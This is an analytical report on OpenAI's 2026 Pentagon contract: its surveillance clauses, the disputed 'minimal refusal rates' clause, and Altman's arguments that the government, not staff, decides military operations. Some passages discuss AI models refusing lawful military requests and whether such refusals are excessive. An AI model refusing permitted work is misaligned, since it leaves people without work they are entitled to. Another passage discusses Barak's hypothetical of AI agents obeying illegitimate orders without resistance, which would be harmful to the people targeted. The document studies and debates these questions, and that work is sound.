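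The Pentagon, however, signed with OpenAI seven weeks after the memo, on terms that OpenAI says left the safety stack with the company. Tillipman says the Pentagon was willing because OpenAI's structure removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. But OpenAI runs the stack and can update it, so an updated filter could block a request mid-operation whether or not OpenAI had the right to impose it. Either the Pentagon accepted that risk, or the unpublished terms restrict when OpenAI may change its filters.

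### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The March 2 amendment prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asked what that means for Americans whose data the military collects incidentally. He is a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, but wrote in a personal capacity.

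Intelligence agencies have long distinguished between targeting Americans and collecting their data incidentally while looking for something else. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, but it could still argue that it had not deliberately tracked any of them. Tillipman also warned that the word "intentionally" "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract also covers foreseeable by-products.

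The meaning of "surveillance" is also unclear. The government has maintained for years that it means collecting information, not searching information the government already holds. An AI model would mostly be used for searching. The amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data, which suggests a broader meaning, but Laperruque noted that OpenAI had not indicated that the contract defines "tracking" or "monitoring".

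He also asked how the exclusion of intelligence agencies would work when their staff sit on joint task forces with other military units, or ask another unit to run a query for them. He asked, too, how OpenAI would make sure the government wasn't relying on a self-serving reading of the law that no court had reviewed. The executive branch has never published its reasoning for how data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, even after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant.

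OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Laperruque directly. The closest it came was in a question-and-answer section published nine days before his article, where it wrote that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning" to use the system for it. OpenAI said it was confident that the law, the contract, the safety stack and its own staff would together prevent such use. Altman told critics on X that OpenAI would "continue to learn and refine as we go", and the company said it would join a Pentagon working group that would discuss privacy, among other subjects.

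None of this addresses incidental collection. The statement about illegality is also weaker than it sounds, because officials can sincerely believe mass surveillance is illegal while defining the term narrowly. Laperruque points out that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a statute it said allowed this.

### Four illustrations

The cases below are invented illustrations. They assume that OpenAI has described its contract accurately.

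Suppose the Pentagon uses an OpenAI model to prepare a lawful strike that many of the company's staff think is unwise. The Pentagon makes that decision, and OpenAI has almost no recourse afterwards. The contract allows any lawful use, even an unwise one, so OpenAI can't terminate it for breach. Its engineers could warn that the model is bad at the task, and its executives could decline to supply a newer model or renew the deal. Altman's remark about Iran and Venezuela fits this case, provided that both operations were lawful. He doesn't discuss whether they were in any of the published quotations.

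If an officer asks for a plan to shut down a foreign city's power grid and the model refuses, OpenAI has in effect made that decision months earlier, when it trained the model and set the filters. The officer can complain or take the work elsewhere. OpenAI can then keep the refusal, or relax the filter if it concludes the filter was too strict. If Altman's assurance of February 27 is in the contract, the government can't compel the company to relax the filter. But if the plan is lawful, the Pentagon could argue that the refusal denies it a use it paid for, which is the conflict Tillipman identified. It could also shift its spending to a supplier whose model refuses less.

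Purchased data is a harder case. Suppose an Army unit buys phone-location records from a broker and asks the model to identify everyone who visited a certain building near a base. Many of the visitors are Americans. The Pentagon first decides whether this is "deliberate tracking" of Americans or a search for foreign spies that incidentally includes them. Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts had already raised a possible gap in the law on analyzing such data at scale. OpenAI could block the request, argue that the amendment covers any "use" of purchased data, and threaten to terminate the contract. Its argument is much better than it was under the February text. But OpenAI has to notice the request first, and if the unit uploads a table of anonymous device numbers, a filter may be unable to tell that the devices belong to Americans.

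The last example is an operation that OpenAI's staff think is illegal. Lawyers at the Pentagon and elsewhere in government first decide whether it is legal, and the military will act on their opinion unless a court or a superior stops it. OpenAI could object, use its safety stack to block further requests, and terminate the contract. If it were right about the law, the Pentagon would have gone outside "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI would have good grounds to leave, but if it were wrong, it might be in breach itself. The dispute would also involve classified facts, some of which OpenAI's staff might not know.

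Laperruque illustrates why the legal opinion matters with memos that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel produced in 2001, which claimed that the government could lawfully conduct dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the government revoked them as unsound. A supplier that promised to support lawful uses would have had to challenge that reasoning, probably without having read it.

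A supplier may not know whether its product was used in a strike. The Intercept reported that Amodei, when asked by Bloomberg News, said he did not know whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. OpenAI's cloud arrangement should let it see more than Anthropic could. But OpenAI couldn't tell from a request to sort images of buildings which ones the military would bomb, or why.

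### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The contract papers also show some of what the Pentagon wanted from the safety stack. Biddle (2026) reported on September 8, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that an updated version of the 2025 prototype contract, labeled "P00003", called for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same label.

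OpenAI denied having accepted the clause. Evans said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the executed contract did not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

The government gave conflicting answers about whether the document was the real contract. A Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the attorney told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the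 phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

Both accounts are possible. The attorney may have assumed too quickly that papers released under a request for executed contracts were executed. The two sides could also have revised the text while keeping the label P00003, in which case the February 6 signature would not show that OpenAI accepted this wording. Bliss's statement is the weaker denial, because it would be true even if the clause had been in force in February and a later version had replaced it. Evans's statement that OpenAI had "never agreed" to the clause would be false in that case. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the relevant page of the signed contract. No resolution has been made public.

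Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. Evans himself says it proposed the clause and OpenAI turned it down. If he is right, the episode is some of the best available evidence that OpenAI could defend its control of the product, since the Pentagon then signed without the clause.

It is less clear what the Pentagon meant. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably referred to "little or no safeguards on the model being used". A milder reading is that the military was tired of models refusing to answer questions about weapons or casualties that military work routinely requires. The heavy redactions make it hard to tell which reading is right.

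Direct Message News also pointed out that OpenAI could train a model to refuse less often without any clause requiring it. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models wouldn't rule this out, because a model can refuse far less than the public ChatGPT and still have some guardrails. To find out what OpenAI had supplied, someone would have to give the same requests to that model and the public ChatGPT and compare the refusals.

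### What the military has done with OpenAI's models

The clearest public evidence concerns office work. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on its GenAI.mil platform, with approval to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, MeriTalk reported. Press reports in February had already described a custom ChatGPT for military personnel, but Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that it was added to the platform after months of security testing. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by then, according to Fortune (2026), but they had joined before ChatGPT Mil launched, so the figure doesn't measure how many use it.

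There is less evidence from classified networks. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, for networks that hold secret and more highly classified data. A spokesperson said some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. In a statement quoted by DW, it described the permitted uses as "lawful operational use". It also said the companies had accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. It used the same standard for all the companies, although OpenAI had announced limits of its own.

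The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's tools for use in "military scenarios", but did not identify any. OpenAI also had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced its surveillance amendment on March 2. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* noted that Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, had once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA. But the overlap between Cyber Command and the NSA gives Laperruque's question about shared staff and borrowed access practical importance.

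A contract with a cyberwarfare command doesn't show how the command used the software. No public report has tied an OpenAI model to a named strike or raid, and there is no publicly known case of OpenAI blocking a military request or of the Pentagon contesting a refusal.

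## Why did Altman say the government should decide, and does the argument hold?

The published quotations from the all-hands include Altman's conclusion, that staff "don't get to weigh in", but little of his reasoning. He gave more of it in public that week, when he took questions on X on February 28, the day the bombing of Iran began, and spoke at a Morgan Stanley technology conference in San Francisco on March 5.

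Altman argued that an unelected company should not overrule an elected government on the use of force. He also argued that OpenAI could keep its safeguards if its models were good enough, and that a less careful competitor was ready to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

### The democratic argument

In his question session on X, Altman wrote that the unelected leaders of private companies should not have as much power as a "democratically elected government." Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces many of his answers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as though they outranked the government. He was surprised that so many critics seemed to trust technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters. When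 people asked about mass surveillance and automated killing, he usually replied that setting national policy wasn't his role, according to TechCrunch's *No one has a good plan for how AI companies should work*.

Altman said at the Morgan Stanley conference that "we have to trust in the democratic process" and that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies." He thought it "bad for society" for companies to refuse government work because they dislike whoever holds office. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* cited the Wall Street Journal for his remarks.

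Altman never set the argument out formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. Elected officials, and the people they appoint, hold the authority to use military force.
2. Nobody elected OpenAI's executives or employees, or appointed them to such a role.
3. People without that authority should not put their own judgment in place of the judgment of those who have it.
4. So OpenAI should not decide whether a particular military operation goes ahead.

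Amodei also accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not AI companies. But it is hard to tell whether a supplier has replaced the government's judgment with its own or has only used its judgment about its own product.

Altman also appealed to consistency. On X he described an industry that tells the Pentagon that AI will decide geopolitical conflicts and that China is rushing ahead, then adds, "But we won't help you, and we think you are kind of evil." He said he wouldn't react well to that either. This gives AI companies a reason to sell to the military, but not to keep quiet about what the military does.

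### What the argument rules out

A supplier might try to command a military operation, veto it, set limits in advance, decline to sell, or voice an opinion. Altman's argument that only elected officials and their appointees may order a strike clearly rules out OpenAI commanding one, but nobody in the dispute said it should.

Altman's argument also rules out an OpenAI veto over lawful operations. Someone on X asked him whether OpenAI would turn off the tool if the government violated the rules. He said it would, "in that very unlikely event", but not "because we disagree with a particular (legal military) decision." He therefore kept the power to stop illegal uses, which is consistent with his argument because the law both gives officials their authority to use force and limits it.

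Limits set in advance are different because the government agrees to them. If a Pentagon official signs a contract that keeps a model out of autonomous weapons, an appointee of an elected president has made that decision and could have bought from another company. Altman's argument is compatible with such limits, and he had just negotiated some.

The Pentagon objected even to these. According to Semafor, the Pentagon's view in January was that the military decides how to use AI models, as it does with any other technology or weapon it buys. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* after Anthropic's court victory in August. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a "mission-critical AI vendor" that "reserves control over lawful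 military uses of its technology."

Thayer has a practical point. A limit that looked harmless at signing might block something commanders need in the middle of a war, when changing suppliers is slow. That is a reason for the Pentagon to reject such terms or negotiate them carefully, but a company doesn't take authority from anyone by proposing them.

Altman also kept a limit that is hard to reconcile with leaving such questions to elected officials. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports his pledge that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". If Congress passed a law permitting it and the president signed it, elected officials would have decided, but Altman would still refuse based on his own reading of the Constitution.

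Altman could reply that the Constitution overrides any statute, and that OpenAI's refusal wouldn't stop the government from finding another supplier, so OpenAI would be controlling only its own conduct. That's a good reply, but Amodei could give much the same one. He too was refusing to supply something that might be legal, and he had argued that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI.

The two executives therefore disagreed more about how a company should hold out against the government than about whether it may. Altman said on X that Anthropic seemed to care more about writing "specific prohibitions" into the contract, while OpenAI was comfortable citing existing laws. He added that if he could have only one, he would choose technical safeguards over documents.

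Declining to sell is also compatible with the democratic argument, because a company that sells nothing to the military hasn't overruled anyone. Judge Rita Lin made a similar point about the buyer in March, when she temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

Altman's complaint at Morgan Stanley about companies that stop working for the government depends on a further premise, that companies have a civic duty to help. He doesn't seem to have considered that duty unconditional. He opposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, and in the same interview he said companies should work with the military if it respected "legal protections" and the industry's shared red lines, Bond and Brumfiel reported. OpenAI could also have afforded to decline. During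 the session on X, its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, put the deal's value at "a few million $", compared with revenue of more than $20 billion.

Altman's argument gives the least support to his most widely discussed remark. Giving an opinion about a strike doesn't take the decision away from anyone, and people in a democracy give opinions on wars all the time. Altman himself criticized the Pentagon that weekend, calling Anthropic's designation "a very bad decision" and adding, "If we take heat for strongly criticizing it, so be it." The designation was an official act by the same elected government, though not a military operation.

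A supplier may have other good reasons to stay quiet about operations. Its staff know less than the commanders do, and a customer may not want to hear from them. But those reasons concern competence and business, and are separate from Altman's argument that the government should decide. His remark follows from that argument only if "weigh in" meant "have a deciding say" rather than "express a view".

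### Did Anthropic want a say over operations?

Altman wrote on X, "I think Anthropic may have wanted more operational control than we did," and NDTV reported that he made a similar suggestion at the all-hands three days later. He hedged both times, and he wasn't present for Anthropic's negotiations.

Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on February 24 that he wouldn't let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual use cases, Axios reported. CNN's paraphrase of what Altman told his staff a week later also used the phrase "individual use cases". Altman may have been repeating a condition the Pentagon had put to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

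In a February 27 post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" and demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", according to the copy in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. If the Pentagon is entitled to every lawful use, any limit on a lawful use looks like a veto, and Hegseth's charge depends on treating limits and vetoes as the same thing.

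Anthropic denied wanting to make military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on March 5 that Anthropic had never believed a private company should "be involved in operational decision-making". He said its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", meaning whole categories of use. Sarah Heck of Anthropic later said under oath that the company had proposed a contract clause stating that the license gave it no right "to control or veto" the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions.

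The Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted "operational control" is Emil Michael's account of the December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders reportedly told officials to call them for exceptions. A company that grants or refuses exceptions during a crisis is making something close to an operational decision, whatever it intended. But Heck's clause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic wanting that power, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic demanded it. Anthropic wanted a ban on two kinds of use, and "operational control" was probably the wrong description of that.

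### When the president's own authority is in doubt

Altman treats the elected government as a single body, but the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and the president command of the armed forces. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally has to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees. Presidents of both parties have claimed the power to order limited strikes on their own. If a president exceeds his authority, a supplier that defers to him is siding with him against Congress, which is also elected.

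Both of Altman's examples raise this problem. A defender of the Iran strikes can cite the many presidents who bombed first and reported afterwards, and can claim self-defense, which the United Nations Charter permits against an armed attack. A critic can answer that a sustained bombing campaign is a war, which only Congress may start, and that without a valid claim of self-defense the Charter requires the Security Council's approval. The length of the war matters too. The war was three days old when Altman spoke to his staff. Two days later, Gizmodo cited a Politico report that it might go on through September, far beyond the 60 days.

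In Venezuela's case, US prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug offenses in 2020, so the government could present the raid as an arrest. A critic can reply that bombing a foreign capital goes beyond law enforcement. The closest precedent is the 1989 invasion of Panama, when US forces captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who was also under US indictment. US courts convicted Noriega, but the UN General Assembly called the invasion a flagrant violation of international law. Convicting Maduro in an American court therefore wouldn't show that the raid on Caracas was lawful.

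On X, Altman limited his deference to "legal" military decisions, but none of the published quotations from March 3 contains that limit. He may have taken it for granted, since he also wrote that the US government is "an institution that does its best to follow law and policy."

His position is defensible even where the law is unclear. An AI company is badly placed to decide what the president may do without Congress, a question American courts often refuse to answer. If suppliers each applied their own theory of war powers, the military couldn't rely on any of them.

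But Altman also wrote on X, "If we were asked to do something unconstitutional or illegal, we will walk away," and invited people to visit him in jail if necessary, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Would Rather Go To Jail'*. OpenAI can't keep that promise if it always accepts the government's view of what is legal. Someone at the company has to be able to say that an operation looks unlawful. So even on Altman's own terms, staff should get to weigh in on whether a strike is legal, if not on whether it is wise.

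### How much democracy is in the process?

Elected officials also disagreed with each other about military AI. On the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) insisted in a letter to him that "life-and-death decisions to use deadly force must remain in human hands". Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was elected, as the president was. Altman could answer that one senator doesn't make policy, and that until Congress passes a law the executive branch runs the military.

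Tillipman objects that the rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and single companies, without the public deliberation and accountability that go into a statute. She notes that the March 2 amendment resulted from public backlash, not formal legal review, and that officials and researchers then debated its terms on X. She thinks Congress and the courts should answer these questions. If she's right, Altman was asking his staff to trust a democratic process that had mostly not taken place. He could still argue that letting a company decide privately would be no more democratic.

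OpenAI also tries to influence the rules it says it will defer to. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that the company lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for some serious harms. Platformer concedes that lobbying is, to some extent, part of the democratic process. OpenAI's lobbying isn't a reason to give it a say in air strikes, but it makes Altman's picture of a powerful government and a deferential company less convincing, at least outside military operations.

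A deeper worry is that AI could weaken a check democracies have relied on, people's willingness to refuse illegal orders. Salon (2026) quoted the argument that constitutional protections in the military depend on that willingness. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a related argument about civilian government in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), published on the day of the all-hands. He was giving his own opinions, not OpenAI's.

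Barak imagined AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Its leaders could then order large numbers of tax investigations into their political enemies. Each agent might behave well on its own task and still have no way to know why it had been given that name. Human employees go home, read the news and may work out what is happening, and they can leak or refuse. If agents replaced them, an elected government's orders would meet less resistance than ever before, so it would matter more whether the orders were legitimate.

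None of this shows that AI companies should run the military. Barak welcomed the conditions in OpenAI's deal, and he wanted the industry to measure and report the risk of AI-enabled surveillance as it does the risk of bioweapons. He also wrote that it was "up to us" to make sure OpenAI's models don't help people select targets without very extensive testing first, which is a limit set in advance. His position is compatible with Altman's argument, but not with the idea that the company should have no views about how the military uses its models.

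### Which government?

Gizmodo also objected that even if governments should be more powerful than companies, OpenAI would still have to choose which government to obey. It operates in every country except Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Trump has threatened to annex Canada, where OpenAI operates. Canadian officials had recently met OpenAI executives after it emerged that the company had flagged a future mass shooter's account and not told the authorities. OpenAI promised Canada new protocols, which another government might find too strict or too loose.

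The simplest reply is that each government decides how its own forces use what it buys. The Pentagon decides for the US military, and Canada decides for its own. This works well as long as OpenAI's customers aren't in conflict with each other. It works for both of Altman's examples, since Iran and Venezuela are among the seven countries where OpenAI doesn't operate.

Altman's argument would fail in a serious dispute between two democracies that both use OpenAI's models. He couldn't choose between them by deferring to elected government, because both would be elected, so he'd have to choose on some other ground, such as American law or his own view of who was right. Altman told staff he was considering doing business with NATO, whose member governments don't always agree. He would also have to make a political judgment, as an unelected executive, about which governments are democratic enough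 to deserve deference.

Gizmodo argued that Altman meant Trump when he said the government should decide, and predicted that he wouldn't defer in the same way to a Democratic president or a European leader. Nobody can test the prediction about a Democratic president while Trump is in office. American law applies to OpenAI in a way that Canadian or German military policy doesn't, so some favoritism toward the US government would be natural whoever was president.

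### The competitive argument

At the all-hands, Altman also said he hoped that OpenAI would have "the best models" and that this would encourage the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected "at least one other actor, which I assume will be xAI," to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." According to Gold, he also told staff that governments should work with labs that enforce safety standards and not with companies that have fewer protections.

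He seems to have concluded from this that OpenAI should stay in the market and compete on quality. Tom's Guide explained the reasoning that if the more cautious companies step back, those with fewer safeguards could dominate military AI.

Altman's argument works best if the Pentagon prefers OpenAI's models even with the safeguards but would use xAI's if it had to. If xAI's model were as capable as OpenAI's, the Pentagon would have no reason to put up with an annoying safety stack. If xAI's model were much worse, OpenAI's withdrawal would hurt the Pentagon badly, and OpenAI could demand stronger limits than it did. xAI's model, Grok, may well have been between these extremes in March. xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", but officials didn't see Grok as a wholesale alternative to Claude, Axios reported.

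Anthropic's experience is the best available test of whether good models protect a company's safeguards, and the result is mixed. Before Hegseth met Amodei, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was continuing the talks only because it needed Anthropic immediately. The official added, "The problem for these guys is they are that good." Claude's quality kept the Pentagon negotiating, but didn't persuade it to accept Anthropic's two limits, and may have made officials angrier about them. Even so, Judge Lin noted in August that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

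OpenAI negotiated at a good moment, when Michael was looking for replacements for Claude. He later recalled, "I needed to hurry and find alternatives," according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, relaying a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI's advantage was likely to shrink as more companies signed up. In an Associated Press report on PBS, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already said that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI were willing to accept the Pentagon's policy. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so it had more choice than when Altman made his argument.

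Critics of this reasoning worry that competition could push AI companies to loosen their limits, Tom's Guide reported. Each company that expects a rival to drop its safeguards has a reason to weaken its own. Altman's request that the Pentagon offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company was a sensible answer to this, because companies with the same limits can't compete by loosening them. But the Pentagon would have to insist on those limits, and its stated policy was to remove them.

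The "annoys them" remark fits Tillipman's reading that the government only tolerates the safety stack, since a government that is "willing to work with us" could change its mind. She adds that this tolerance is limited because xAI is willing to do more. But Altman may have been talking about whether the Pentagon would keep buying from OpenAI, rather than what it could do under the contract it had already signed. The remark is good evidence that he saw the safeguards as commercially vulnerable, but weaker evidence about their legal force.

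The competitive argument is also in tension with the democratic one. Altman wanted the government to be more powerful than AI companies, but he was counting on OpenAI's market strength to make the government accept limits it disliked. He can hold both views if the company bargains over its product before it signs and then leaves lawful operations to the military, but not if any pressure on an elected government is illegitimate.

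### Did Altman change his mind later in 2026?

Altman restated the democratic argument after Judge Lin's March ruling, in an interview with the journalist Laurie Segall. He said the most important national security decisions should go through "a democratically elected process" and the people appointed under it, "not me, and not the CEO of some other lab", according to TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*. He said he still mostly trusted the system of checks and balances, but had been "miscalibrated" about "the intensity of the current mood of mistrust".

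In March Altman told staff that the Pentagon makes the operational decisions. By the summer he was also deferring to the government on when to release a product to the public. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, after the Trump administration pressed it to stagger the release. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with top officials, and that OpenAI said it had the government's go-ahead before the wide release on July 9.

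In September he confirmed that the administration had also reviewed Astra, a more powerful model, before its release. He told Axios that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The framework for these reviews can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so voters can't see the rules for these reviews.

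## How did the press, rivals and the public receive the remarks?

Most of the public anger at OpenAI that week was about the Pentagon deal, and it began before Altman spoke to staff at the March 3 all-hands meeting. His remarks got wide coverage but few responses from named people. Reporters and headline writers supplied most of the interpretation, and some made OpenAI sound weaker than his quoted words support.

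### From a quotation to a headline

CNBC's story focused on operational decisions being up to the government, which is close to what Altman said. Business Today, rewriting CNBC's story, kept the idea in its headline with the words "operational calls are up to the government". ABC News was even more careful, putting "make operational decisions" in quotation marks so readers could tell which words were Altman's.

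Bloomberg went further. Its source quoted Altman as saying, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Bloomberg wrote in its opening line that OpenAI "doesn't get to make the call" about what the Pentagon does with the company's software, and NDTV reprinted the story under a headline saying OpenAI "has no say over Pentagon decisions". The headline's wording probably came from Bloomberg, because Telecomlive ran the story under the same one, though NDTV's standard notice leaves open that its own staff wrote it.

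The meaning widened at each step. "What the Pentagon does with its software" covers surveillance of Americans, which the contract restricts, as well as operational decisions. "No say" is accurate if it means no deciding vote. Many readers would take it to mean no influence at all, although Bloomberg reported in its own story that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise.

The Guardian presented OpenAI as a company that "can't control" the Pentagon's use of its AI. TechCentral.ie attributed nearly the same claim to Altman in its headline, "OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman". The claim is right about the military's choice of where to bomb, but it goes beyond the evidence if "use" means everything officers do with the model, because OpenAI says it keeps its models in the cloud, runs its own filters and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI argued that these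 arrangements made its red lines "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract.

OpenAI may be wrong about that, since much of the contract is secret and legal experts doubt the published clauses. But Altman doesn't give up the claim in any of the quotations from the all-hands. According to CNBC's source, he told staff that OpenAI would build the safety stack it thought necessary. TechCentral.ie's headline therefore reports a concession he isn't known to have made.

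Newser's page carries two versions of one headline, one with "Hegseth" in the driver's seat and the other with "Pentagon". The "Pentagon" version is safer because there is little evidence that Altman named Hegseth.

Tom's Guide led with xAI, and its headline said Altman "warns" that Musk's company could tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." In the quotation, Altman only assumes that xAI will be the company to say this. Tom's Guide also reported that the transcript shows him "facing intense questions from employees". That may well be true, but no outlet has published any questions from the meeting. The Times of India wrote that "few at the company wanted to hear" his point about competitors, without quoting anyone there.

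### Who responded to the remarks themselves?

Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, is the clearest example of a named critic citing Altman's words to staff as evidence that the safeguards are weak. She relied on the "annoys them" remark, not on the lines about Iran and Venezuela. Tom's Guide also reported that unnamed critics thought the Pentagon would end up interpreting the contract's limits, but they were criticizing the deal rather than Altman's remarks.

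Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, defended the principle Altman had put to his staff. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reported on Luckey's interview with the New York Post. Luckey said that military decisions should stay "in the hands of the people", acting through the officials they elect, and that anyone who wants defense companies to go beyond the law wants a "corporatocracy". He pointed to Google, which left the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against using AI to analyze drone footage. He warned of a world where technology executives have "more foreign policy power than the president of the United States."

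Luckey was talking about Anthropic, and Angelo doesn't report him mentioning the all-hands. He said he would follow the government on whom he "can and cannot sell to", which is a somewhat different question and mostly a matter of obeying the law on arms sales. A company could do that and still tell the Pentagon that a particular strike was a bad idea. Anduril also depends on military customers, so Luckey has a commercial reason to reassure them. His comments are better evidence that Altman's principle is familiar in the defense industry than that people there approved of how he put it to staff.

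Amodei had accepted much the same principle before Altman spoke. He repeated it two days after the all-hands, in response to the Pentagon rather than to Altman.

### The boycott and the robot signs

By the morning of March 2, a day before the all-hands, Kahn was reporting a "mounting backlash" against OpenAI. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that some ChatGPT users canceled their accounts and moved to Claude, which reached number one in Apple's App Store, before OpenAI added the surveillance clauses that Altman announced on March 2. Claude therefore reached the top of the chart before Altman told staff at the all-hands that they didn't get to weigh in.

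The size of the boycott is unclear. The Decoder and Tom's Guide both wrote that "some" users had left or were boycotting ChatGPT, while Inside Telecom's *Sam Altman Meets D.C. Lawmakers to Defend OpenAI’s Pentagon Partnership* called it a "massive user boycott". None of the three gave a number. The App Store ranking doesn't show how many people left ChatGPT, because it compares apps with each other. It suggests that people were downloading Claude unusually fast, but someone can install Claude and keep paying for ChatGPT.

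Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026), published two days after the all-hands meeting, opens with Altman's bad timing in announcing the deal rather than with what he told his staff.

The remarks may still have kept the boycott going. A customer already uneasy about the deal could easily have read "You don't get to weigh in on that" and canceled. Daily cancellation figures would help test this, but a jump after March 3 could also have had other causes. Within four days of the meeting, The Information published an angry memo by Amodei, Anthropic confirmed that it had formally received the supply-chain risk designation, and OpenAI's head of hardware resigned over the deal.

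On March 6, protesters planted signs depicting AI robots on the National Mall in Washington. The caption of an AFP photograph in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* says they were protesting the deal, which it describes as OpenAI's "decision to allow the Pentagon to use its AI technologies". The protesters could have read about the all-hands by then, but the caption doesn't mention it.

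### Amodei's memo

Some press coverage could lead readers to mistake Amodei's memo for a reply to Altman's remarks. TechCentral.ie reported that Amodei "lashed out hard at Altman in a memo on Wednesday", which would be March 4, the day after the all-hands. Newser described the memo at the end of its article on the meeting, introducing it with "Meanwhile".

Amodei's memo became public on Wednesday, but he wrote it about four days before Altman's remarks and can't have been answering them. The Information, which obtained the memo, reported in *TITV Breaking News* (2026) that Amodei addressed his employees "on Friday", February 27. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, also dated it to within hours of that day's announcements.

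Amodei's 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees, The Decoder reported. In it, he called OpenAI's arrangement "80% safety theater", meaning that most of its safeguards were for show. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons". He also wrote that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not given "dictator-style praise to Trump".

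Amodei's "safety theater" charge was about the deal as OpenAI first announced it, before the March 2 amendment added purchased data to the surveillance clause. His criticism may still apply to the amended deal, but the memo can't show what he thought of the new wording.

Nolan reported that Amodei lost some goodwill over the memo. People who had broadly sided with Anthropic pointed out that many of the OpenAI employees he had insulted had signed letters supporting the company. On March 5 Amodei apologized "for the tone" and wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". This went beyond apologizing for rudeness, but Nolan doesn't report that he retracted any particular claim about OpenAI's contract.

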